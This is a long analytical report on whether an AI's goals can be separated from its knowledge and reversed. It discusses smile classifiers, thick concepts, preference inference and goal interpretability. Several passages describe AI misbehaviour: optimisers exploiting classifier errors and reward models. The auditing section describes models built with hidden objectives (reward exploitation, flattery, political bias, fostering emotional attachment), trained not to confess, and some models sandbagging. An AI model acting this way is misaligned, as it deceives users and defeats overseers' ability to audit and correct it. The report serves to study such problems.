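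Hibbard later proposed further safeguards, such as counting anyone who has died as maximally unhappy, so that the machine has no incentive to kill unhappy people. This is a sensible change to the rule f in the notation of the three rooms, but it doesn't help the machine determine what happiness is.

Hibbard was right to expect that capable systems would be good at recognising what people mean, but capability alone doesn't determine which category they learn. Somebody has to set the category's boundary, through labels, the choice of training data or a learning method that happens to favour human categories. If "free of values" means that nobody's preferences affected the boundary, the kind of smile classifier Hibbard needed isn't free of values.

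### Words that describe and judge at once

Designers are likely to care less about smiles than about qualities such as cruelty, honesty and courage. Philosophers call concepts of this kind thick concepts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* defines as specific evaluative concepts that are also substantially descriptive. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) gives "cruel", "kind", "tactful" and "boorish" as examples. Somebody who calls a teacher cruel condemns her and conveys something about what she does, whereas "bad", a thin concept, would condemn her without much description.

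The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a word like "cruel" picks out some purely descriptive qualities and adds the speaker's disapproval of them, and that these two parts can be separated. If he was right, engineers could in principle build a detector for the descriptive qualities alone and then attach whatever goal they liked to it.

John McDowell argued in 1981 against the view that a word like "chaste" stands for a descriptive quality plus approval. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument around an outsider who observes a moral community from a great distance. If the view were right, the outsider should be able to identify the descriptive quality, ignore the approval and correctly predict whom the members will call chaste in new cases. McDowell finds it implausible that this would always work, because the cases the members group together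 may have nothing in common except how they relate to what the members care about. An outsider who ignored those concerns would see no pattern in the cases and could not predict new ones.

This conclusion is limited, because McDowell's outsider hasn't even tried to make sense of the community's admiration for chastity. McDowell doesn't say that the outsider must share it. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept", likewise thought that an insightful observer could learn to predict how such a word is used without accepting the values behind it, provided she grasped its evaluative point in imagination. Anthropologists can do this, as can novelists writing about people they dislike.

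Hare replied that he saw no difficulty. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. This person can also predict that others will call someone with slightly different qualities kind, because he knows what they tend to esteem. Blomberg objects that Hare has assumed what he needed to prove, namely that there are descriptive qualities to recognise. Hare's observer also seems to make his prediction partly by thinking about what other people esteem, which is close to what Williams said he would have to do.

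Blomberg nevertheless considers McDowell's argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often. It rests on an intuition about the outsider that not everyone shares. Simon Blackburn, for example, accepts that there may be no single descriptive feature behind "funny" or "gross", but thinks there is one behind "cruel" and "courageous". A description could also pick out exactly the chaste acts, which would be enough for an engineer, without being part of what "chaste" means, in the way that "H2O" picks out water.

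An engineer may not need to find a single feature shared by every instance of a concept. Blomberg mentions Jonathan Dancy's argument that connectionist models, an early kind of neural network, show how somebody could learn to apply a concept whose instances share no descriptive feature. McDowell's outsider does badly because he is looking for one quality to track, whereas a network can combine thousands of weak clues without anyone being able to state the rule it follows.

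A network that has learned to use "cruel" from human writing is an outsider of the sort Williams described, or can at least do what one does. To predict what people will call cruel, it probably has to represent much of what they care about, including suffering, intention and whether the victim could have refused. It doesn't have to care about any of this, any more than Dung's professor of moral philosophy does. So a value-laden classifier doesn't prevent goal reversal, and somebody could use its scores to avoid cruelty or to seek it.

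The designer can't keep the classifier and change whose idea of cruelty it contains. Suppose most of the people who labelled the examples saw nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive, and the designer later comes to think it cruel. If boiling lobsters and boiling carrots both score 0.02, the designer can't use the score to tell them apart, which is the same problem faced by the designer who wanted sincere smiles, and needs a new category.

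### GPT-4 and the difference between knowing and caring

The old argument resumed in 2023, when the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, gave generally reasonable answers to ethical questions and mostly did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should conclude that making AI safe was somewhat easier than they had believed.

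Barnett's argument was about a step between understanding human values and caring about them. The institute's writers had treated it as hard to produce an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is and agrees with ordinary people's judgement. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent when asked. GPT-4 answers openly, and Barnett expected that designers would soon be able to use a successor as an adequate "human value function". He expected that getting a machine to pursue the outcomes that function rates highly would remain a separate problem. People often misreport him as accusing the three of having predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, or as claiming that GPT-4 cares about those values.

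In this report's terms, Barnett was saying that a good classifier for "outcomes people judge good" was nearly available. That would be a large step beyond the smile recognition Hibbard proposed.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He argues that the complexity of human wishes matters because designers have only unreliable methods of shaping preferences, and these are less likely to work for complicated preferences than for simple ones. Barnett has some support in the 2008 essay, where Yudkowsky describes the real problem as communicating category boundaries to the machine. But the same essay includes the AI that recognises smiles perfectly and wires up people's faces, so Yudkowsky was not relying on poor recognition alone.

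One participant suggested that GPT-4 might make the target simple after all, because designers could give a machine the short instruction to ask GPT what is good instead of writing out human values. Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks that it solves much. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the machine and use all of its information. Bensinger asked what problem this solves that asking people doesn't. A built-in model would be more convenient, and its speed would matter if the machine made thousands of decisions a minute, but it wouldn't make the machine act on the answers.

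Soares made a different objection, about the classifier itself. GPT-4 can tell that somebody should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In his view, the difficult part of specifying values was always finding concepts that are still worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues them as hard as it can, rather than answering questions like this. He doubts that ordinary people can find such concepts directly either. Under such strong optimisation, small flaws in a model's picture of human judgement might have large effects. When Barnett asked him for a prediction, Soares imagined training the coming models only on data from before 1990 and asking them what a superintelligence should do. He didn't expect them to come up with the kind of indirect proposal that researchers have since invented. An example would be having the machine work out what people would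 want if they knew more.

Soares also conceded that if indirect proposals like that work, learning what people value may not be especially hard. He thinks most of the problem is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. This is the training claim again, and he and Barnett come closest to agreeing here, because Barnett never said that GPT-4 had solved that problem.

Another participant questioned the distinction itself, asking how Yudkowsky knows that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them. The participant argued that nobody had looked inside the network and found a prediction with no preference attached, and that people could steer its behaviour fairly well, which might be some evidence about its motives. This is a fair challenge to any confident claim about what GPT-4 did or didn't want, but it doesn't affect the possibility claim, which requires only that some system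 could have the knowledge without the preference.

More recent evidence on unfamiliar moral cases gives Barnett's view some support. The encouraging results of SciFi-Benchmark come partly from cases that no real person has faced, but these may not be new to the models, because readers and reviewers discuss the plots of well-known stories at length. A stricter test would use dilemmas written after the model's training ended and compare its answers with those of people who were also seeing them for the first time. Even then, the test would measure how often the model is right about cases the testers chose, not about the cases a machine would choose for itself in pursuing a goal.

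### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 rooms, and its smile classifier scores each one. Nearly all the scores are sensible, but five rooms contain lifelike replicas of smiling faces, and in another five, real people are smiling behind scarves.

| What is in the room | Number of rooms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles in plain view | 495 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
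| No smiles, and nothing like them | 495 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Replicas of smiles | 5 | 0.99 |
| Real smiles behind scarves | 5 | 0.01 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "smile", the classifier is right about 990 of the 1,000 rooms, or 99%, and most engineers would be pleased with it. An agent that wants smiles and picks the room with the highest score will still choose a replica every time. An agent with the opposite goal picks the room with the lowest score, so it also fails every time, by choosing a room where people are smiling behind scarves.

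The minus sign has reversed the ranking correctly, but the two agents are vulnerable to different mistakes. The smile-seeker can be misled by false positives, which the classifier wrongly accepts, and its opposite by false negatives, which the classifier wrongly rejects. Suppose engineers notice the replicas and retrain the classifier until the replicas score 0.30. Its accuracy rises to 99.5%, and the smile-seeker now picks a room with a score of 0.95 and finds real smiles there. The agent with the opposite goal still walks into a room full of people smiling behind scarves. Engineers could have missed this however much they tested the smile-seeker, because it never picks rooms near the bottom of the ranking.

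The two goals also need not be equally difficult. If there is an empty room with a score of 0.00, the agent that avoids smiles succeeds at once, while the agent that seeks smiles has no equally simple way to succeed. But if the agent that avoids smiles can switch off the lights, it can lower every score without affecting any smiles.

The classifier's errors do more damage when the agent searches more options. If replicas make up 0.5% of a very large stock of options, and the agent examines n options at random and takes the best, it will choose a replica whenever it finds at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995^n, which is about 5% for 10 options, about 39% for 100, and over 99% for 1,000, even though the classifier is equally accurate in each case. An agent that examines few options will therefore seem to share its designers' idea of a smile, but will no longer seem to once a faster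 computer lets it examine many more.

Bensinger similarly says that the smile examples were always about goals that work when a system pursues them weakly but fail when it pursues them hard, not about machines that are bad at understanding people. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a story in which an AI whose goal is to make people smile proposes injecting them with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, so the AI looks for a way to make their brains produce opiates. Each fix removes one kind of false positive, but a more capable search finds another.

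Something like this can happen when developers train language models. They often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's ratings to score answers, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. This method is recognisably descended from Hibbard's plan. If training goes on too long, the scores can keep rising while people like the answers less. Developers can collect fresh ratings as the model changes, much as Hibbard recommended in 2004, or limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

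An agent can also pursue a score less aggressively. If the smile-seeker chose at random among its 100 highest-scoring rooms, it would find real smiles 95% of the time, or 99% if it chose among all the rooms scoring above 0.5. But it would give up the very best rooms, supposing it could have recognised them. In the exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky named "soft optimization" as something he would like an AI to value, but he doubted that a model would learn to value it from ordinary human writing, since people don't normally do so.

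A machine told to avoid harm will favour whatever its harm classifier scores lowest. If it searches widely, the lowest scores may belong to harms the classifier misses, such as a slow poison. If someone steals the machine and reverses its goal, it will favour whatever looks most harmful to the classifier, which might be a film set covered in stage blood. That error isn't reliable protection, because plenty of real harms look harmful too, and the thief needs only a few of them to score higher than the film set.

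## Can a learning agent's goals be told apart from its beliefs?

Anyone who wants to reverse an agent's goal has to know which part of the agent is the goal. That part is obvious in the three-room agent, but a trained network may have no part labelled as the goal, so an engineer may have to infer the goal from the network's behaviour. But behaviour depends on goals, beliefs and decision-making skill together, and very different combinations can produce the same behaviour.

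### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed this problem for a machine that learns people's preferences by watching them. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants, not a training score, and p turns R into a policy. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Any pair of p and R for which p(R) matches the person's behaviour is a possible description of that person.

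Suppose an agent can either tell a joke or start a quarrel, and always tells the joke. Its classifier gives the predicted result of the joke a score of 0.8 for smiling, and that of the quarrel 0.2. At least three descriptions of the agent's goal and beliefs fit these facts.

| What the agent wants | Value of joke | Value of quarrel | How it chooses | What it does | What it does after a minus sign on the values |
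|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 0.8 | 0.2 | Highest value | Joke | Quarrel |
| No smiles | −0.8 | −0.2 | Lowest value | Joke | Quarrel |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Fixed habit | Joke | Joke |

The agent in the second row hates smiles but is so bad at getting what it wants that it always picks the action it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given the negative of that function. The two minus signs therefore cancel, giving (−p)(−R) = p(R) in every situation, however many actions there are.

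Putting a minus sign in front of the values would reverse the behaviour of the first two agents but not the third. Changing the planner would reveal the difference between the first two. If an engineer repaired the second agent's decision-making so that it picked the highest value, the agent would start quarrels. An assistant trying to help these agents would face the same difficulty, since making people smile would serve the first agent's goal but not the second's.

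Watching the agent for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. With stronger assumptions, an observer can identify a goal from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions this requires in principle: the observer sees everything and can design new environments, while the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly. Assuming optimal behaviour rules out the second row of the table, but real people, and probably real networks, don't behave optimally.

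### Why the simplest description may be the wrong one

Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation, can't be used to choose between a goal and its opposite, even though most people would dismiss the second row as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for p and R, one can write a program for −p and −R by adding a few symbols, so the two programs are almost equally long.

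The third row does even better, because "it wants nothing and follows this policy" is barely longer than the policy. No complete description of the agent can be much shorter than its policy, because the policy can be worked out from any such description. The third row is therefore one of the shortest descriptions available.

A sensible description of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how the person falls short of rationality. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such details require judgements that the policy alone doesn't settle.

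The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent one in which the sensible description is a single character. The argument works only in languages where simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, take little code, but ordinary languages are like this. Counting running time as well as length doesn't favour the sensible description either.

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Engineers sometimes have better evidence. If they wrote a planner to choose the highest value, they know that the second row is false. If they instead trained a whole network on scores for its behaviour, the scores can't rule out the second row, because an agent that fitted it would have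 received the same scores.

Different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Reading an agent's program might settle which combination it has.

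One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anybody who could read the program could tell these two versions of Alice apart, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that. Trained networks have no variable names, so the reader would first have to establish what each part represents.

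### Trading beliefs for values

The two Alices differ in both what they believe and what they want. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has shown that a difference in beliefs can hide a difference in values even when both agents are perfectly rational.

Suppose an agent is about to enter a room where the people are either cheerful or grieving. If it tells a joke, 12 people will smile in a cheerful room and nobody will in a grieving one. If it sits quietly, 3 people will smile in either room. One agent thinks the two moods are equally likely and gives every smile one point. Another thinks the room is cheerful with probability 2/3, and gives each smile half a point in a cheerful room and one point in a grieving one.

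| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the joke | 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 0 = 6 | 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4 |
| Expected value of sitting quietly | 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 3 | 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 2 |

Both agents tell the joke. They would agree about any other choice too, because Taylor uses a general method to construct the second agent from the first. She doubles the weight of every world in which some condition holds (here, that the room is cheerful), then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. She also halves the utility of everything that happens in the worlds where the condition holds. The doubling and halving cancel, leaving only the rescaling, which in this example divides the expected value of every action by 1.5. New evidence about the mood doesn't make the agents choose differently either, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is in each kind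 of room.

The recipe works only if utility can depend on the world as well as on the outcome. Three smiles are worth 1.5 points to the second agent in a cheerful room and 3 in a grieving one. This preference is plausible, since somebody might well care more about cheering up the grieving. But if an observer knew that a smile was worth the same in both kinds of room, a bet would reveal the agent's beliefs. If the agent could choose between ten smiles if the room is cheerful and ten if it is grieving, and it preferred the first offer, it would have to think a cheerful room more likely.

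Decision theorists have long disagreed about what to assign probabilities and utilities to. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains that Leonard Savage assigned probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, which he treated as a different kind of thing, while Richard Jeffrey assigned both to whole possible worlds. The difference matters little if the consequences cover everything the agent might care about. For example, Taylor's recipe also works in Savage's system if "three smiles among the grieving" and "three smiles among the cheerful" count as different consequences.

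Goal reversal still works under Taylor's recipe. A minus sign in front of either agent's utilities reverses all its preferences, so the two reversed agents still agree. But the recipe makes the effect of a new goal harder to predict. Suppose an engineer gives both agents the goal "every smile is worth one point" and leaves their beliefs alone. Each agent then chooses between two offers. The first gives 4 smiles if the room is cheerful, and the second gives 5 if it is grieving. The first agent values these offers at 2 and 2.5 points, so it takes the second. The second agent values them at about 2.7 and 1.7, so it takes the first. Before the change, both would have taken the second offer. An engineer who had only watched the agents could not have predicted that they would now disagree.

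Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has described a broader version of this trade between beliefs and values, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. He represents each event as an arrow on a graph, with its probability along one axis and its probability multiplied by its utility along the other. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and utilities but not which action the agent prefers. In Demski's example, going left has a value of 0.25 and going right −0.25. After a 30-degree rotation, the values are 0.97 and 0.29, so the agent still goes left. The rotation also makes the agent's own choice evidence about which world it is in, which Demski accepts is counterintuitive. Savage's axioms rule out such rotations, but Demski thinks this is unfair.

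A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that financial traders exchange preferences for beliefs in this way every day. One can explain the price of a risky asset by saying either that investors have realistic beliefs but dislike risk, or that they don't mind risk but overestimate the chance of a loss. Traders often use the second description because it makes the calculations easier, and they don't have to believe that it describes what investors think.

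Goals and beliefs are easier to tell apart if the observer already knows one of them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent performs well enough at its goals, an observer who knows those goals can recover an approximate model of the environment from its policy. The reverse inference is from policy to goal, for an observer who already knows how the environment works. Factored systems also give engineers separate evidence about beliefs. In a system like the robot arms described earlier, they can compare the world model's predictions with what the camera later shows, whatever goal the arm is pursuing.

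### When learning redraws the categories

An agent's goal about smiles can change when its category "smile" changes. Taylor argues that the most natural way to state a goal is in terms of the agent's ontology, its account of what kinds of things exist. An agent tends to revise that account as it becomes more intelligent, and it then has to work out what its old goal means in the new terms.

Suppose an agent starts with a single category for smiles and gives every smile a point. Later it learns to distinguish amused smiles from posed ones. It could keep giving a point to each kind, or it could decide that amused smiles had been its goal all along and give points only to those. Both policies fit everything it did before, because it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. In this case, at least, the first policy is the obvious default.

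There may be no such default if the new categories cut across the old ones. An agent whose goal is to protect fish might learn that a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. If it then sorts animals by ancestry, no complete branch of the family tree contains all the fish without also containing cows. Taylor compares this kind of revision to discovering that a house has more rooms than one thought and that they connect differently. Somebody would have to distort the old floor plan to make it fit the new one.

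Researchers have proposed general methods for translating goals from one ontology to another, but Taylor finds them unsatisfying. A commenter replied that this is very weak evidence that no method exists. Taylor answered that, ideally, a new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail, but changes in physics haven't been like that. One could look for the translation that distorts the old categories least, but somebody would have to decide how to measure distortion, and she thinks this decision is more like a preference than a question rationality can settle.

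People's goals seem to survive changes in how they understand the things they care about fairly well. For example, people didn't stop caring about their friends when they learned that human bodies consist of atoms. This suggests that a goal can survive even a large change in how an agent understands the things the goal is about, as long as the agent can still pick out most of the same things.

Engineers can avoid reinterpretation by keeping the classifier fixed, as in the possibility claim. But then nothing the agent learns can improve its goal. The agent that chose replicas of smiles would keep choosing them even after it had learned, in another part of the network, that they were plastic.

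### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor combines these arguments into what she calls the obliqueness thesis, which rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. According to Taylor, agents don't tend to divide neatly into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence grows. Becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but doesn't lead every agent to the same values.

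One of her arguments comes from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting many small programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the algorithm's probabilities for these need not converge on any particular value. A designer would struggle to use them to store a goal that reasoning won't change, because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and the algorithm keeps adjusting its probabilities for them to fit its other beliefs. If the designer introduced a symbol for the agent's utility, the agent's judgements about that symbol would shift in the same way. This shows that one leading model of reasoning doesn't separate beliefs from values, though a designer might still build an agent that does.

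Taylor also discusses Yudkowsky's story of the aliens who pay for paperclips, and largely accepts it, but she notices that it replaces values with beliefs. Readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky gives them ordinary human wants and a strange belief about who is paying. But more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about what the aliens reward, and perhaps about what counts as a paperclip. If beliefs can replace values this easily, she argues, it would be surprising if intelligence affected only the beliefs.

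The argument from duality shows that an observer can describe an agent in two ways, but not that the agent has no separate parts. The three-room agent's utility function stays the same whatever its world model learns, even though an observer could describe the agent differently. Taylor herself regards this argument as weaker than her argument that only highly intelligent agents can come close to maximising expected utility.

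A commenter on Taylor's post maintained that the weak form of the orthogonality thesis survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have any coherent utility function over categories that closely match reality, and could acquire it by some path of learning. Taylor also thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so they may largely agree on this point. They disagree more about how closely intelligence and values are connected in practice. Taylor guesses that the angle between the two is about 3 degrees, which would make values depend almost entirely on intelligence, while the commenter suspects 60. Nobody has said how to measure this angle, and Taylor admits that it is unclear what question her guess answers.

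Her thesis is a bigger problem for the replacement claim than for the possibility claim. Even if an engineer changes exactly the right part of a learning system and successfully gives it a new goal, the system might reinterpret that goal a year later.

### Looking inside the network

If an agent's behaviour can't reveal its goal, its internals might. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested a simple version of this idea. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting artificial data points. They then trained a probe to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a fair test, the probe did no better than chance, and a more flexible probe also failed.

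Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a network doesn't directly encode its goal, because networks can realise the same goal in many different ways. Many different weight settings can indeed produce the same function. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1, or by −2 and then by −3. If a network has one layer of ten hidden units, those units and their connections can also be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. A probe that reads the weights has to learn that all these settings produce the same function.

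But this makes the information hard to read from the raw weights, and doesn't show that it is missing. The weights determine everything the network does, so one could run each network on data from both tasks and see which it sorts correctly. This would identify the task unless the network did well at both. The networks also differed in how they sorted points, which in terms of the three rooms is a difference between classifiers. The experiment didn't compare networks that used the same categories for opposite purposes.

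Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objections are harder to answer. They describe a mouse searching a maze for cheese, and ask how anybody could tell whether it wants cheese, a particular brand of cheese, or relief from hunger. The mouse might reliably find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. In that case, an engineer who searched its brain for a representation of cheese would not find one. They conclude that nobody can measure goals objectively, and propose studying how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. They accept that existing measures may still be useful in suitable settings.

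Other researchers have had more success by studying the network's activity while it works. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model programming tasks with two to four listed steps, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the text) whose output encodes the next step. They could read the step from this output a few tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began to write the code for it, and another language model judged the reading at least partly correct about 90% of the time. When they copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same step in C++.

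To choose its next step, the model needs information about what the user asked for and how much of it is already done. The first resembles a goal and the second a belief, and the researchers altered them separately, using a wider set of 250 heads. When they made the heads read the list of steps from a different prompt, the model switched to that prompt's next step about 94% of the time. When they copied over the information about progress, the model skipped a step it had not yet done, as predicted, about 57% of the time. Making the same change to randomly chosen heads had this effect about 3% of the time.

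This is some of the best evidence that a learned system can keep something like a goal apart from something like a belief. But the goal was written in the prompt, and the model appears to keep rereading it rather than carrying it forward. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that on some philosophical accounts this wouldn't count as having a goal, because the model doesn't maintain one continuous intention. The result also doesn't show how to find a goal that training has put into the weights and that isn't written in any prompt.

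### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditing exercises try to find that kind of goal. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, then ask investigators to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise with a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. Three of four teams found it, using access to the model's internals and training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with another exercise, in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

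Four teams and one model are a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them and had an AI agent investigate them. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

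The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect to continue, raised this to 58.0% without examining the suspect's internals. Tools that read or altered internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but slightly reduced it on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Success rates may be lower on real systems, because the researchers added each behaviour through a short, narrow course of training, which can leave unusually clear traces.

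The researchers trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour they wanted to add. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents, which reported that tests of a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 had revealed the behaviour. When the researchers told these models that they were PRISM-4, the models behaved accordingly. Their apparent goal could therefore have come from something closer to a belief about what PRISM-4 does.

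An audit can correctly report that a model argues against AI regulation without establishing why. The model might oppose regulation whatever its effects, expect regulation to do harm, or be acting as it thinks PRISM-4 would. A tester could give it convincing evidence that a particular law had worked well. If the model then supported the law, its opposition was probably based on a belief about the law's effects. If it still objected, it might have a preference against regulation or just be bad at learning from evidence.

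## Which training methods leave a system able to serve a different goal?

Even if an engineer can find and change a system's goal, the system may pursue the new goal poorly. Suppose a robot has spent its whole training making people smile, and an engineer reverses its goal. Its classifier still scores faces exactly as before, but the robot is bad at stopping people from smiling because it never had a reason to learn about things that would help, such as fire alarms. The replacement claim, read strictly, is true of this robot, since it has a new goal and its old classifier. But how well it can pursue the new goal depends on what else it learned, and some training methods teach much more than others.

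The AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design, which is close to Bostrom's thesis, means that people could build a highly capable AI for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. This is a demanding version of the replacement claim, because the system has to serve the new goal with what it already knows. After some readers of his essay objected that only the first kind should be called "orthogonality", Millidge agreed that he needed a better word for the second and suggested "well factoredness".

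### Why a separate goal is expensive

In Millidge's account, a factored system that plans with a world model can switch goals at runtime. Engineers can replace the reward function that ranks its predictions without changing the rest of the system, as with the robot arm that took its goal from a photograph. The drawback is that planning takes a lot of computation. With 5 possible actions at each step, there are 9,765,625 plans of 10 steps. A good planner examines only a small fraction of them, but it has to plan again as the situation changes.

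Engineers can do most of this work in advance by training a policy, which goes straight from a situation to an action, or a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a situation onwards. Either way, the network stores the results of extensive trial and error for one goal and can reuse them with little computation. A policy that is excellent for one reward may be very bad for another, much as a commuter who has memorised only the turns to the office can't use them to get to the airport.

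Some systems have no separate world model. Millidge's example is the original deep Q-learning, which trained a single network to estimate, from a video game's screen, how many points each move would bring. Training gives such a network no reason to keep details that don't affect the score, but it doesn't always remove them. Millidge therefore goes a little too far in thinking that the network learns only what matters for its reward and that nobody can recover the rest from it. With further training, the network can also learn to use such a detail if it is still visible on the screen. Without that training, nobody can count on the network containing the information.

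Millidge concludes that people shouldn't expect full flexibility by default, because a system that could serve any goal would have to learn about everything that might matter to some goal. He expects designers to choose different balances between flexibility and how much the system must learn. This trade-off applies even to systems with a separate world model. One reader pointed out that if two agents have the same computing power, but one has a goal that depends on metals and the other a goal that depends on prime numbers, the first will almost certainly end up knowing more about metallurgy and the second more about primes.

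Reversing a system's goal should be easier than switching it from a goal about metals to one about prime numbers, because opposite goals require much of the same knowledge, as with the comedian and the saboteur. But opposite goals can still require different facts about the same subject.

### What a smile-seeker can afford not to know

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied which facts an agent can safely ignore. They call the agent's full situation a state, and merging two states means letting the agent treat them as the same. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where an agent could track where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

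A strict way of merging states is bisimulation. In the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states s and s′ may go into the same class only if they meet two conditions for every action a:

- The immediate reward is the same, so r(s, a) = r(s′, a).
- The probability of moving into each class of merged states is the same from s as from s′.

These classes stay the same when the goal is reversed. If r(s, a) = r(s′, a), then −r(s, a) = −r(s′, a), so the first condition still holds when every reward is negated. The second condition doesn't involve rewards. An agent that has merged its states in this way for cleaning dishes therefore has every distinction it needs for making them dirty. But it can't choose plates to match the wallpaper, because that goal depends on something it has ignored.

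Another way is to merge states whose optimal action values are equal. An optimal action value is the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action in a given state and then acts as well as possible for its goal. The merged states are all the agent needs for its original goal, but a small example proves that they are not always enough for the opposite goal.

A robot stands at the door of a party. A lamp on the wall is lit if the fire alarm is connected. The robot has time either to turn off the music (action a), which will stop two people smiling, or to walk to the alarm button (action b) and then decide whether to press it. In state s1, the alarm is disconnected, so pressing the button has no effect. In state s2, the alarm is connected, and pressing the button will stop five people smiling. The reward is the change in the number of people smiling, and later rewards count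 as much as earlier ones.

For a smile-seeking robot, action a is worth −2 in both states. Action b is worth 0 in both, because the robot will reach the button and leave it alone. Since the two states have the same optimal action values, the robot may treat them as one state and ignore the lamp. An engineer then negates the rewards.

| | s1: alarm disconnected | s2: alarm connected |
|---|---|---|
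| Original goal: turn off the music (a) | −2 | −2 |
| Original goal: walk to the button (b) | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed goal: turn off the music (a) | 2 | 2 |
| Reversed goal: walk to the button (b) | 0 | 5 |
| Best action for the reversed goal | a | b |

The reversed robot should turn off the music in s1 and walk to the button in s2. If it has merged the states, it must do the same thing in both. When the two states are equally common, always turning off the music earns 2 on average and always going to the button earns 2.5. A robot that noticed the lamp would earn 3.5. All three robots could have the same perfect smile classifier.

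Bisimulation would have kept s1 and s2 separate. Pressing the button brings a reward of 0 if the alarm is disconnected and −5 if it isn't, so the two situations at the button belong to different classes. Action b leads to one of these classes from s1 and to the other from s2, which breaks the second condition. Bisimulation compares the results of every action, including foolish ones, whereas optimal action values assume that the agent will avoid foolish actions from then on. A smile-seeker that pressed the button by accident one time in ten would value b at −0.5 in s2, so it would have a reason to keep noticing the lamp.

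The example shows that an agent can lose a distinction the opposite goal needs, but not how often this happens in real networks. A network may keep distinctions its training goal doesn't need, and an engineer can check whether it still registers the lamp.

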